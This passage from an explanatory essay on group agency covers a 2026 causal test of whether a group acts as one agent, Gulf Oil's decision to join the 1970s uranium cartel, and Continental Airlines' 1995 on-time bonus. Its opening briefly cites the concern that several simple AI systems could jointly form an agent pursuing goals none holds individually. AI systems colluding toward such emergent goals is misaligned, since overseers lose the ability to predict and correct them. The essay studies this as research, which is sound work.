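The dispute might be easier to settle if we could measure how much a group behaves like one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a way to do this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They were mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has separately, but their method applies to any group.

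It compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member, with their own preferences and choices. The simple model replaces the members with one decision-maker who pursues a single goal. An analyst changes something in the detailed model, such as how much some members want a certain outcome, and works out what the group will do. The analyst then translates that change into the simple model's terms and works out what the single decision-maker will do. If the two answers match for every change that can be translated, the simple model is a faithful summary and the group counts as one agent. If they match only roughly, the size of the error shows how far the group is from being one agent.

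A shared goal is not enough for a group to pass the test. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two people who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same reward: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. But two separate people may get stuck at 0, since neither can do better by switching alone. The simple model, which treats them as one agent, then makes a wrong prediction even though they want exactly the same thing.

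To try the test on voting, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens therefore gain from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a formula of the same form.

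The researchers then changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these changes to predict how the countries' goals would change, and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its original level. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
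|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% smaller |
| Median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% larger |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make it worthwhile to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. The citizens' formulas add up to a formula of the same form, so a country under this rule is exactly equivalent to a single agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. This equivalence isn't guaranteed under median voting, but the countries still behaved very much like agents. Under the last rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country, and treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the changes.

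Whoever is chosen as the random dictator has perfectly coherent preferences, so the country pursues a definite goal on any one occasion, but that goal does not stay the same from one occasion to the next. Part of the error also comes from the lottery, because no model could predict the country's choices without knowing who had been drawn.

The success of the VCG rule is more revealing for the debate about realism. A country under this rule passes the test as well as any group could, but its goal is just the sum of its citizens' preferences, so it is about as clear an example as a reductionist could want. A country with one permanent dictator would also pass, although Pettit would say that it had no mind apart from the dictator's. The test measures how unified a group's behaviour is, and a group can be highly unified and still be easy to explain through its members. To apply the test to the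 IASB, we would need to know how the board's standards would have changed if its members had wanted something different, and interviews about what they did want can provide only part of that information.

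## Gulf Oil and the uranium cartel: how roles, rules and policies make a decision the company's own

The philosopher Peter French looked for a company's intentions in its rules for making decisions. In his article *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), three executives have to decide whether the Gulf Oil Corporation will join a world uranium cartel, a group of producers who agree on prices and divide up the market. They have a large amount of paperwork from lower levels of the company, including factual reports, contingency plans, the positions of various departments, financial estimates and legal opinions. All three vote to join.

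French used the example to argue that Gulf itself decides to join and can be morally responsible for doing so. Gulf had belonged to a uranium cartel earlier in the 1970s, and the investigations and lawsuits that followed made many of its internal memos public. With these memos, we can compare French's account with what Gulf's managers did.

### Three votes and one decision

French describes an internal decision structure as having two parts. One is a chart of roles, which shows what posts exist and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as a rule that a decision to join a cartel counts as Gulf's only if the holders of three particular posts approve it. Others concern policy. If the decision also fits the company's established policies, Gulf has made it for reasons of its own. French finds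 these policies in the company's certificate of incorporation, its annual reports and its past conduct.

If the three executives followed the correct procedure but voted to give one of Gulf's mines to a friend, the procedure would make the gift Gulf's act. On French's account, however, Gulf would not have done it intentionally, because giving mines away serves no policy of an oil company.

French takes "three people voted yes" and "Gulf decided to join" to be two descriptions of the same event. The idea comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an act may be intentional under one description and not under another. Hamlet intends to stab the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, but he does not intend to stab Polonius. Gulf's decision structure makes it true that Gulf decided, much as the rules of chess make it true that someone who moved a piece of wood has put a king in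 check.

Gulf's reasons can also differ from those of its executives. One executive may have taken a bribe, and another may have had no particular reason for voting yes. French holds that Gulf's reason would still be to reduce competition and so pay higher dividends. He adds that colleagues reworked each report before it reached the three executives, which diluted the personal motives of the people who wrote it.

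But a decision can fit a policy without being made because of it. Davidson held that a person's reason for acting must be among the causes of the act. If all three executives had taken bribes and never thought about dividends, their decision would fit Gulf's policy only by luck, and it would be odd to say that Gulf joined the cartel in order to raise its dividends. French therefore needs policies to influence executives' decisions as well as provide a standard for judging them afterwards.

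### How Gulf joined

Gulf had a chart of roles. In *United Nuclear Corp. v. General Atomic Co.* (1980), a dispute over uranium contracts, the New Mexico Supreme Court described how Gulf had organised its uranium business and which of its people dealt with the cartel.

| Part of Gulf | Work | People who dealt with the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Head office, Pittsburgh | Management and legal advice for the whole company | General counsel |
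| Gulf Minerals Resources, Denver | Finding and mining uranium; overseeing the Canadian subsidiary | Zagnoli (president), Allen (lawyer) |
| Gulf Minerals Canada | Developing the Rabbit Lake mine in Saskatchewan | Ediger (president) |
| Gulf Energy and Environmental Systems | Selling uranium and building reactors | Hoffman, Hunter and later Gregg |

The United States had barred its power companies from using foreign uranium, and prices elsewhere were low. Gray, in *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel*, describes how the Canadian government helped to organise the producers into a cartel in response. It wanted Gulf to take part because Canadian law might allow an export cartel only if every Canadian producer joined. Gulf had not proposed the cartel and had reasons to stay out. It already had a market for its uranium, and its parent company was subject to American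 antitrust law.

On 23 March 1972, Canada's energy minister, Donald Macdonald, told Gulf's representatives that he "urgently hoped" Gulf would participate, and implied that the government could make an agreement compulsory. In April one of Gulf's lawyers advised the general counsel in Pittsburgh that the company had to decide before the producers met in Paris on the 20th. Zagnoli and Allen went to the meeting, where Allen said that Gulf's management would not take the antitrust risk without a satisfactory statement from the US Justice Department. On 28 April someone at head office concluded in a memo that resisting the Canadian government would almost certainly have severe consequences for Gulf.

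At a meeting in Canada on 9 May, according to the government's minutes, an official asked whether Gulf was prepared to go ahead and take the risk, and Ediger said yes. But Ediger wrote in his note of the meeting, "No one asked me so I kept my mouth shut." Later that month, Ediger, Allen, Hoffman and Hunter flew to Johannesburg, where the producers adopted rules that divided up markets, set minimum prices, and named one member to lead the bidding for each contract and another as runner-up. By June, Allen was reporting that Gulf would not approach the Justice Department after all, because Gulf Minerals "had agreed to take a business risk".

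Gulf later claimed in its defence that the Canadian government had forced it to join. Some of its own papers weaken this defence. In May, Ediger planned to propose changes to the producers' agreement to emphasise the government's direction. In July, Gulf officials still found the government's role "a bit fuzzy". In September, a Gulf lawyer advised the company's representatives to treat the government's involvement as "the party line", since more involvement meant more protection for Gulf. According to Time's *Energy*, another lawyer wrote in June about the advantages of membership and suggested that Gulf could blame the Canadian government if the cartel came to light.

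The US House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held hearings from May to December 1977, published in two volumes as *International uranium cartel* (1977). Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, John Moss, believed Gulf had broken antitrust law in its Toronto offices and quite possibly at its headquarters too. Gulf officials denied it. In May 1978 the Justice Department charged Gulf with a criminal antitrust violation, and Gulf pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt.

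The judges in the New Mexico case thought one could reasonably infer that Gulf "wanted to be compelled", but said they accepted none of the evidence about the cartel as conclusive. The case had never reached a full trial because the trial judge had entered a default judgment after finding that Gulf's partnership, General Atomic, had withheld cartel records in bad faith. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had also called the claim of compulsion "spurious", while saying that his government had asked the producers to take part. In 1981 Gulf tried to stop another lawsuit by arguing that foreign governments had mandated the cartel. NZPA-Reuter's *Top U.S. court refuses to halt anti-trust suit* reports that the US Supreme Court refused to halt the suit and gave no written opinion.

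How much the cartel achieved is also uncertain. The price of uranium in the United States rose from about $6 a pound in 1972 to about $40 in 1975. Time reports that Gulf blamed the reactor maker Westinghouse for the rise, because Westinghouse had promised its customers uranium it did not own and then had to look for some. Gray thinks the cartel contributed little or nothing to the rise, and that market forces had made the cartel irrelevant by early 1974.

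### Where the record departs from French's picture

The papers that the New Mexico judges and Gray quote show advice going to Pittsburgh, a condition stated in Paris, a contested answer in Canada and a business risk accepted in Denver, but no vote by three executives. Gulf was a member of the cartel by June 1972 and stayed long enough for Gregg to represent it on the operating committee. Gulf clearly joined, but it is hard to say who decided that it should, or on what day.

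The company's reasons are also unclear. In French's version, the executives serve one policy, profit through reduced competition, and the real Gulf had that reason too. One of the lawyers who had advised Gulf that it could legally join told the House subcommittee that the cartel's purpose was "to completely frustrate free competition". But Gulf's managers also wanted to stay on good terms with the Canadian government and to avoid breaking American law. Joining helped relations with Canada but risked breaking American law, so whether the decision fits Gulf's policy depends on which of these policies one compares it with.

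Some of Gulf's stated reasons were partly for show. On French's account, a company's records reveal its policies, but Gulf's lawyers were preparing the "party line" as a reason to give a future court. Gulf may still have had reasons of its own, since individuals also prepare excuses in advance, but an investigator cannot identify those reasons from the company's official statements alone.

Historians can also explain the decision by Gulf's circumstances, with little reference to anyone's motives. *The Uranium Club* (2024) argues that Gulf's part in the cartel depended mainly on where its mines lay, and on knowledge and technology from the oil industry that had helped make new deposits worth mining. An oil company with no Canadian mine would not have faced the same pressure from Ottawa. This explanation is compatible with French's account, since circumstances limit people's decisions as well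 as companies', but it means that Gulf's decision structure explains less of what the company did.

### How a policy gets into a decision

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described how policies influence decisions three decades before French's article. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon treats a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises. Value premises state what to aim at, and factual premises state how things are and what an action would lead to. An organisation guides its members mainly by supplying premises. It tells them what to aim at, sends them information, trains them, and gives them rules of thumb for recurring problems.

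A week after the Johannesburg meeting, Hunter wrote Hoffman a memo that fits this description closely. Hunter argued that Gulf had to plan its foreign and domestic marketing together to "optimize the company position", and concluded from Gulf Minerals' figures that the company would make more profit if production in New Mexico began in 1978 rather than 1976. The value premise was Gulf's profit, and the factual premise came from another division. Whatever Hunter personally hoped to gain, the memo's reasoning concerned what would be good for Gulf.

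Simon's account helps to fill a gap in French's by showing how a policy can be among the causes of a decision. People use the policy as a premise when they write reports, compare options and reject proposals, so other people may have excluded most of the alternatives by the time three executives vote. Simon calls the result a composite decision, because its parts come from many people even when one person signs it. If all three executives took bribes, their votes would still have causes other than policy, but the company's aims might explain why joining the cartel was on the agenda and why staff had drafted a plan for it. If the bribes also explained the agenda and the plan, French would have to give up the claim that Gulf joined for its own reasons.

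Premises also carry over from one decision to the next. Once Gulf's lawyers had settled on compulsion as the company's defence, its representatives could treat that as fixed when they commented on a draft or spoke at a meeting. They no longer had to consider each time how Gulf should explain its membership. This saves effort, which matters to Simon because people have limited time, knowledge and attention. But people may also go on using a premise after the facts have changed. (Why employees accept the premises they are given is a question for the case of Continental Airlines.)

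Simon's theory works best if the company supplies premises that agree with one another. Richard Cyert and James March argue in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that it usually does not. They describe a firm as a coalition of people who have different interests and have never agreed on one ranking of goals. The sales department wants to satisfy customers, while the production department wants a steady schedule. The firm seldom settles such a conflict permanently. Each department deals with its own part of the problem and aims for results that are good enough, which leaves room for the others to do the same.

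Firms also attend to their goals one at a time. A firm may promise quick delivery when customers press for it, and then may cut overtime when costs rise and let deliveries slip. Each decision is reasonable given the goal people are attending to that month, even if the two decisions work against each other. Cyert and March compare this to a political organisation that responds to opposing pressures by going left and then right.

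Gulf's behaviour in 1972 fits this description fairly well. In early April its representatives stressed American antitrust law, at the end of the month head office was worrying about the Canadian government, and by June the company had accepted the legal risk and was trying to reduce it. The conflict between Gulf's divisions never went away. Gulf mined uranium and so stood to gain from high prices, but it also built reactors and owned most of Gulf-United, which made reactor fuel. The Johannesburg rules required cartel members to charge reactor manufacturers and fuel makers at least the minimum price. Gregg later testified that members sometimes discussed such firms, and named Gulf-United as one.

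This makes French's recognition rule harder to apply. If a firm has several goals that it never ranks, almost any decision will fit one of them and conflict with another. People have competing goals too, and someone may save money in January and spend it in July without ceasing to be an agent. But a firm's goals often belong to separate groups, and a change in its behaviour may mean only that one group has gained influence over another.

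### An intention without a shared outlook

Bratman's book *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) offers a way to attribute intentions to such a company. Bratman starts with social rules, which he sees as policies that people openly share about what to do in a certain kind of situation. In an organised institution, some of these rules are about how to settle questions. Gulf might have a rule that a certain committee decides which marketing agreements the company enters. If enough people there share a policy of treating the committee's word as final, its decision becomes the company's authorised position.

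When the committee decides to join the cartel, people in other parts of the company treat the matter as settled. They book flights to Johannesburg, work out prices and turn down sales that the agreement forbids. The decision now plays the same role for the company as a plan does for a person, and Bratman regards this role as enough for the institution to have an intention. Many participants can have their own reasons for following the rule, and some employees may do so only for their wages.

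The company can have an intention without a unified set of beliefs behind it. Davidson held that an intention makes sense only as part of a large and mostly coherent web of beliefs and desires. Bratman thinks this may be true of human minds, but that an institution's intention can guide its actions without such a web. The members who approved the cartel may have disagreed about almost everything except the decision, and the company's procedures may never have settled the questions that divided them.

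This fits what is known about Gulf. People in several divisions acted on a plan to take part in the cartel, which is good evidence that Gulf intended to do so. But there may be no answer to whether Gulf *believed* that the Canadian government had forced it to join. Its lawyers were building a defence on that claim while other officials found the government's role unclear, and nobody may have settled the matter for the company. Courts sometimes have to answer such questions, as when a company is on trial.

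Bratman's institutions meet a lower standard than the group agents of List and Pettit, who require a group's attitudes to be consistent across connected questions. A defender of List and Pettit could object that an intention needs at least some beliefs, since Gulf could hardly plan to sell at the cartel's minimum price without some view of what that price was. Bratman can accept this, because the people carrying out a plan can rely on a small set of agreed assumptions that serve only that plan. The disagreement is about how far consistency has to extend. List and Pettit's requirement makes more sense for a company that has to explain itself to customers and regulators, who will ask about matters that no single plan covers.

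### When the chart is not how things work

In *Corporate Moral Agency* (1980), John Danley challenges French's account with decisions that violate a company's own rules. A company's charter usually permits it to do only lawful business. If the charter is part of the decision structure, an illegal decision is never the company's own, and no company intentionally commits a crime. This result would be embarrassing for French, who meant to make it easier to hold companies responsible.

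French can reply that policy includes what a company regularly does, whatever its charter permits. Gulf's people went on attending cartel meetings, its managers used what they learned there, and its lawyers prepared a defence. That looks like company policy, even if the annual report never mentioned it. But this reply makes it harder to distinguish a company's policy from the habits of whoever has power in it. The difference is easiest to see when others in the company find out about a decision. It was probably a private venture if they stop it and discipline the people involved, but the company has adopted it if they pay the travel costs and promote those people.

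Organisation theorists have raised a broader doubt about whether companies' decisions follow any organisation chart. *Seeing the elephant* proposes to look at how people in companies actually behave and make decisions before asking whether companies are moral agents. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had already proposed a "garbage can" model in 1972, in which problems, ready-made solutions and people looking for something to decide move through an organisation separately, and a decision occurs when some of them happen to meet. For example, a committee may approve a computer system because an enthusiast has been promoting it for years and the budget has to be spent by March, even though the minutes record a careful choice made for the good of the company.

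This counts against taking the official chart as a description of what happens. It is weaker evidence against group agency. Psychologists have found that individuals also misreport the reasons for their choices, and few people conclude that individuals have no intentions. What the company needs is a process that makes its behaviour respond to its goals and information reasonably often, and it may be an informal one. If chance meetings explained most of what a company did, there would be little reason to call it an agent. (Routines can also defeat what a leader wants, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis.)

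### Only people move their bodies

Manuel Velasquez rejects French's view for a different reason. He argues in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that an agent is responsible for an act only if the act originates in that agent, meaning that the agent forms the intention and carries it out by moving a body under its direct control. Gulf has no body, so every signature, phone call and flight to Johannesburg was the bodily movement of a person who could have refused. On French's account, the company forms the intention but its employees make the movements, so no single agent meets both conditions.

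Velasquez also worries that if companies are blamed, managers might escape blame by hiding behind the organisation. Miyasaka lists Velasquez and John Ladd as exceptions in a literature that has mostly favoured corporate moral agency. In a dissertation on French's view, Axeman asks what people mean when they blame a company. They may think it is a moral person, but they may also want it to accept that it caused harm and owes compensation, or they may mean to blame the people who run it.

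Ludwig's claim that an agent must do some things directly leads to the same conclusion about groups. One answer to both Velasquez and Ludwig is that French never claimed that companies act without people. A company can achieve its goals only by getting the people in its posts to act, so the question is whether it can act through them. Velasquez can reply that a person who acts through someone else still does something first, such as giving an order, whereas a company cannot even give an order unless a person speaks. The argument then depends on whether an agent's control has to be direct. If it does, groups cannot be agents, however well organised they are.

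Kendy Hess tries to show that what matters is whose point of view an action expresses. In *The Free Will of Corporations* (2014), Hess argues that a company can have its own commitments about what is true and what is worth pursuing. Some result from formal decisions. Others develop from many small choices, as when staff learn over the years that their company puts safety before speed, or speed before safety. Together, these commitments form a rational point of view, which Tollefsen also requires of an agent.

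Employees can act from this point of view without sharing it. For example, a buyer who cares about the environment may choose a cheap, polluting supplier at work because the company puts cost first. The buyer signs the contract, but the buyer's own values do not explain the choice, so an explanation has to mention the company's commitments. Hess's account also helps with Danley's objection, because commitments can develop through practice and need not match the official organizational chart.

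Velasquez could grant all this and still say that the buyer decided to apply the company's standards and could have resigned instead. The buyer is surely responsible for that decision, but the company may be responsible too, since two agents can share responsibility for one act. A reductionist could also reply that the company's commitments are only patterns in what its employees expect of one another. Hess can accept that these commitments depend on employees and still claim that together they are coherent enough to guide action and may differ from anyone's personal outlook.

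One way to test this would be to replace the people and see whether the company continued in the same direction. Gulf is a poor case for the test because much the same people stayed in the top posts when it turned Gulf Energy into a partnership with a Shell subsidiary in 1973. The New Mexico judges used this continuity of managers, offices and records as evidence that Gulf's uranium business had remained one coordinated enterprise. But the continuity doesn't show whether Gulf's policies or the same few people kept the business going in the same direction.

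### Would more equal companies be better agents?

If a company is an agent because of how it is organised, some ways of organising it may make it a better agent. List and Pettit judge a group's design by three standards: how well the group forms true beliefs, whether its members have an incentive to contribute honestly, and how much control they keep over matters that concern them. *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure* (2026) applies these standards to companies, drawing on findings from sociology and organisational studies. It concludes that the connection between good corporate agents and egalitarian structures is not accidental.

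Each standard gives some reason to expect this. The people who know most about a problem are often far from the top of the company, and in a steep hierarchy their knowledge has to pass through several managers, each of whom may leave something out. Employees whose careers depend on one superior have a motive to report what that superior wants to hear. And if only a few people make the decisions, the rest have little control over what the company does in their name.

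The first two reasons depend on how people behave in actual organisations, so sociological evidence is directly relevant. But it can show only that hierarchy tends to cause these problems, and hierarchy also has advantages. Simon thought that authority helps to coordinate specialists and settle disputes quickly. Equal votes can also produce inconsistent decisions, as they did for the three judges, and someone then has to decide which vote to set aside. The third standard is connected to equality whatever the circumstances, because spreading control among the members is a large part of what makes a structure egalitarian. A critic could therefore accept that equality makes a company fairer to its employees and still ask whether it makes the company better at forming and pursuing its goals.

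Even a fair and effective company may pursue bad goals. If Gulf's employees had voted on whether to join the cartel, they might have agreed as readily as its managers did, since many of them would have shared in the gains from higher uranium prices.

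## Continental Airlines in 1995: how leaders and shared rewards get thousands of people to pull one way

An airline's managers can decide that its planes should leave on time, but carrying that out takes thousands of people who had no part in the decision. Mechanics must check each aircraft, ground staff must fuel it and load the bags, and gate agents must board the passengers. If the bags arrive half an hour late, the plane leaves late however quickly everyone else worked. The delay keeps a gate, staff and equipment from another flight that needs them, and other planes may have to wait for connecting passengers.

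In Harvard Business Review, Greg Brenneman, who later helped run Continental Airlines, describes flying with the airline before its recovery. Passengers kept boarding his plane for 40 minutes after the departure time, although the flight took only 36. Nobody announced the delay, and the crew did not seem particularly concerned. They may have been lazy, or they may have expected other groups of workers to be late, which would make hurrying a waste of effort. If every group expects this of the others, a whole airline can be slow even though all its employees would prefer it to be punctual.

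### The slowest group sets the pace

Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, also known as the weak-link game. Each member of a group chooses how hard to work without knowing what the others will choose. Each person bears the burden of their own effort, but the reward depends on whoever works least. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) presents the game as a firm with four employees, who each choose how many hours of a 40-hour week to work hard. An employee earns 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they work hard, plus a bonus of 6 for each hour of hard work by the employee who chose the fewest. The table shows one employee's earnings for three of the five possible choices.

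| Own hours | Others' lowest is 0 hours | Others' lowest is 20 hours | Others' lowest is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 220 | 220 |
| 40 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

All four do best if everyone works 40 hours, and then nobody has a reason to do less. But if all four work 0 hours, nobody has a reason to do more, because someone who worked 40 hours alone would end up with nothing. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, which means no one can do better by changing only their own choice. So the rewards alone don't determine which outcome a group will reach.

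Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a game of this kind for ten rounds. By the last round, 72 per cent of the players were choosing the lowest level of effort the rules allowed, including at least one player in each of the seven groups. But pairs almost always ended up at the highest level.

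The economist Jack Hirshleifer expected people to do well in weak-link games because nobody can free-ride, or benefit from other people's effort while making none. Someone who slacks lowers their own reward too. Gillet and Van Vugt report that experiments supported this prediction for groups of two and three, but not for larger groups.

Larger groups have more people who might let the rest down. Suppose everyone in the four-person firm has been working 0 hours, and one employee considers working 10. The employee gives up 50 points for certain and gets 60 back only if all three colleagues do the same, so working 10 hours is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least five in six. If the colleagues decide independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to join in. The figure is 83 per cent in a pair and almost 99 per cent in a group of 16.

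### Sixty-five dollars each

Continental lost $619 million in 1994, according to CNN Money (1999), and had lost an average of $960 million a year over the previous four years. Its new chief executive, Gordon Bethune, was trying to save it from a third bankruptcy. INSEAD's *Continental Airlines* (2009), a case for business students, describes a turnaround plan that aimed to improve punctuality dramatically. Bethune believed a team bonus would persuade cynical and demotivated employees to carry out the plan.

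In January 1995 the airline announced the goal of finishing fifth or better in on-time arrivals every month. Each employee would receive $65 for every month it met the goal. It did so in February, and Aviation Week's *Continental* puts the total cost of that first bonus at $2.3 million.

Economists would normally expect such a scheme to fail. It covered all 35,000 hourly employees, so one person's effort made almost no difference to whether they all got the money. If a baggage handler would give up $5 a month to avoid working harder, the extra work is worth it only if it raises the airline's chance of reaching the target by about 8 percentage points, which no single handler could do. Free riding, which is no problem in a pure weak-link game, becomes one when the reward depends on thousands of flights.

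Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that the bonus still raised performance. At some airports, contractors did Continental's ground work, and their staff were not eligible for the bonus. In the 2000 version of the study, Knez and Simester compared the change in performance at these airports with the change at airports where workers were eligible. This helps separate the effect of the bonus from anything that affected both groups alike, such as a new timetable.

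Comparing changes also allows for the possibility that Continental's own staff were more punctual to begin with. *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025) gives some reason to expect this. It finds that a major airline's flights are less delayed when its own employees operate them than when a regional partner does.

The comparison still has two weaknesses, which bias the estimated effect of the bonus in opposite directions. A plane that leaves one airport on time is more likely to reach the next one on time, so the bonus probably helped the contractors' airports as well, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. But Bethune's other efforts to win over the staff presumably reached Continental's employees more than the contractors', so they may explain some of the improvement that the study attributes to the bonus.

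Knez and Simester attribute the bonus's success to mutual monitoring among Continental's employees, who worked in autonomous groups and could watch one another. A loading crew could tell which of its members had been slow to load a plane, while an executive at head office could not. Once a colleague's slowness might cost each crew member $65, they had a reason to speak up.

But a worker who confronts a colleague takes on an unpleasant task for the benefit of 35,000 people, which looks like the same free-riding problem. It is probably milder here, because a remark takes less effort than a month of harder work, and most people care about the opinion of those they work beside every day.

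Brandts and Cooper also point out that the scheme covered the whole company. Employees at one airport could expect their efforts to be worthwhile because employees elsewhere had the same reason to hurry. In *Working Together*, a chapter of his book about the turnaround, Bethune recalls a meeting in Newark at which an employee asked why reservations agents, who answered the phones, should get a bonus for punctuality. The chapter's subtitle, "Which Part of This Watch Don't You Think We Need?", gives the gist of his answer. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' role, since they can do very little to delay a plane. Their $65 makes more sense as a sign that the goal belonged to everyone than as an incentive.

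A shared reward may also get people to cooperate on the wrong thing. Continental paid its employees bonuses based on its place in a government ranking, which counts a flight as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes late. According to *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, Continental was one of the airlines that still recorded some arrival times by hand in 1998. An employee who wrote down 14 minutes instead of 16 would have helped the airline's ranking without getting passengers there any sooner. This doesn't prove that anyone did so, but it is a reason to ask exactly what a group's members have agreed to pursue.

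### Why a small bonus may be enough

In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, each group of four played 30 rounds. For the first ten, the bonus was 6 points an hour, and the lowest effort in the group was zero in 71 per cent of cases. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points for some groups and left it at 6 for others. The groups with a higher bonus coordinated better, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Announcing the old bonus again did not improve coordination. Groups that had learned to work hard mostly kept doing so even after the experimenters cut the bonus.

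These results are surprising if people respond only to the size of the reward, because the larger bonus should have made it much safer for an employee to move from 0 hours to 10. With a bonus of 8 points, an employee who makes that move risks 50 points to gain 30, so it is worthwhile only if each colleague is at least about 85 per cent likely to join in. With a bonus of 14 points, the possible gain is 90, and 71 per cent is enough.

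Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus works mainly as a signal. Everyone learns of it at the same moment and knows the others have too, so each person has a reason to think now is the time to try. In the successful groups, some employees raised their effort sharply and the others then followed. Continental's $65 may have worked the same way, although the airline did not test whether a smaller bonus would have been enough. By late 1996 it was paying $100 for a month in first place, and Aviation Week's *Continental's on-time employee bonuses reach $3.5 million for November* reports that it had paid more than $41 million in total since the scheme began.

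The experiment also suggests that mutual monitoring can work by reassuring people. After each round, the employees saw a list of how hard all four had worked, without names. In a related study by the same researchers, *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, players who saw only the lowest effort were much less likely to recover when the bonus went up. Players could not have used the full list to single out a slacker, since it was anonymous. It helped because it showed them that some of their colleagues were already working hard. Airport employees, too, may get as much reassurance as discipline from watching their colleagues.

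### One voice for a multitude

If a bonus works because everyone notices it at once, a leader might get the same result by speaking. Thomas Hobbes gave leaders a larger role in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that a multitude of people becomes one person when each of them authorises the same representative to speak and act for them all, even if they disagree about everything else. He wrote that "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes them one.

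In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit describes how a group of this kind would work. The members first establish a spokesperson, who decides the group's goals and what it will take to be true, revises both as circumstances change, and assigns the members their tasks. Some spokespersons will direct every step, while others will set up routines, monitor the results and step in if something goes wrong. A chief executive whose airline has flights leaving all day from many airports has to rely mostly on routines.

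Hobbes thought that the members could also authorise the majority of an assembly, as long as they had a way of dealing with ties. Pettit points out that the assembly could settle the general framework and leave particular decisions to smaller bodies, so it would not have to meet about every question. But majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, as the three judges' votes did. A single ruler who notices a contradiction in the orders can correct it alone, but an assembly needs something besides majority voting to keep its decisions consistent.

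An authorised voice also lets a group commit itself. Someone who says "I intend to help you on Saturday" and then stays at home can say that they misjudged their own mind, or that they changed it. Pettit argues that a company cannot use the first excuse, because its official word creates the intention. If it makes a promise, it gives up the second excuse as well. The $65 bonus was such a promise. Continental's employees had little reason to believe management, and paying the bonus for the first month the airline met the target probably did more to convince them than any speech could have.

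### How much leaders achieve

People easily overestimate what leaders do. *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), which Knez wrote with Weber, Camerer and Rottenstreich, reports an experiment in which small and large groups played a coordination game. After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked one player at random in each group to make a speech urging the others to choose the action that would be best for everyone. The small groups then succeeded and the large ones failed, as the researchers had predicted from group size alone. But the players credited the leaders of the small groups for the success and blamed the leaders of the large groups for the failure.

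Continental succeeded despite being very large, so group size cannot account for Bethune's reputation. But the bonus and employees' monitoring of one another might account for much of it, and the experiment is a reason to be careful with books in which chief executives explain how they saved their companies. Leaders were more effective in some other studies, where those who proposed an effort level or set an example raised effort in newly formed groups. They did not rescue groups with a history of low effort, because some members would not follow them.

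Even willing followers may misunderstand what a leader wants. Armies teach commanders to explain the purpose of an operation, known as the commander's intent, so their subordinates can adapt if circumstances change and the plan no longer fits. Lawrence Shattuck, an officer and researcher in the US Army, tested how well this works in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). Company commanders read their battalion commander's orders and then said how they would respond to unexpected developments. Only about a third of their responses matched what the battalion commander wanted.

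These officers had similar training and written orders in front of them, but an airline's employees have less guidance. A gate agent told to "leave on time" may have to decide whether to hold a plane for twelve passengers from a delayed connection. The agent needs to know how to weigh punctuality against stranding customers, and can't learn that from the slogan. This is a problem for Hobbes's theory, because an agent has to pursue its goals across varied circumstances. If the members interpret their leader differently whenever circumstances change, authorising one person to speak for them isn't enough to make them act as one agent.

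### "What should we do?"

An employee who wonders how likely the others are to work hard is asking "What should I do, given what they will probably do?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold argue that people can start from a different question. They explain the difference with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two people each choose High or Low without communicating. The table shows each player's rewards, which are the same as in Jørgensen and colleagues' example of two people who may get stuck at 0.

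| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone can see that both players should choose High, but explaining why is hard if each player reasons alone. High is the better choice for you if the other person is more than one-third likely to choose it. But that person's choice depends on what they expect from you, which depends on what they think you expect from them, and so on. Under standard game theory, the players should choose the same option, but the theory does not determine which one.

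In team reasoning, a person asks "What should *we* do?" and compares the possible combinations of choices. The best combination is for both players to choose High, so each chooses High. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), Bacharach suggests that people tend to think of themselves as "we" when they notice that they have a common interest and can achieve it only by acting together. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), Gold and Sugden propose that team reasoning makes an intention collective.

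Their proposal can define Nora's part in painting the house as whatever the best plan for the two of them assigns to her, so her part could not include hiding Paul's ladder. The proposal also applies to the business school graduates who each intend to help humanity by being selfish. If each graduate has worked out separately what to do, they have no collective intention, even though their intentions match. They would have one if they had asked what they should do as a group and concluded that each should pursue private gain.

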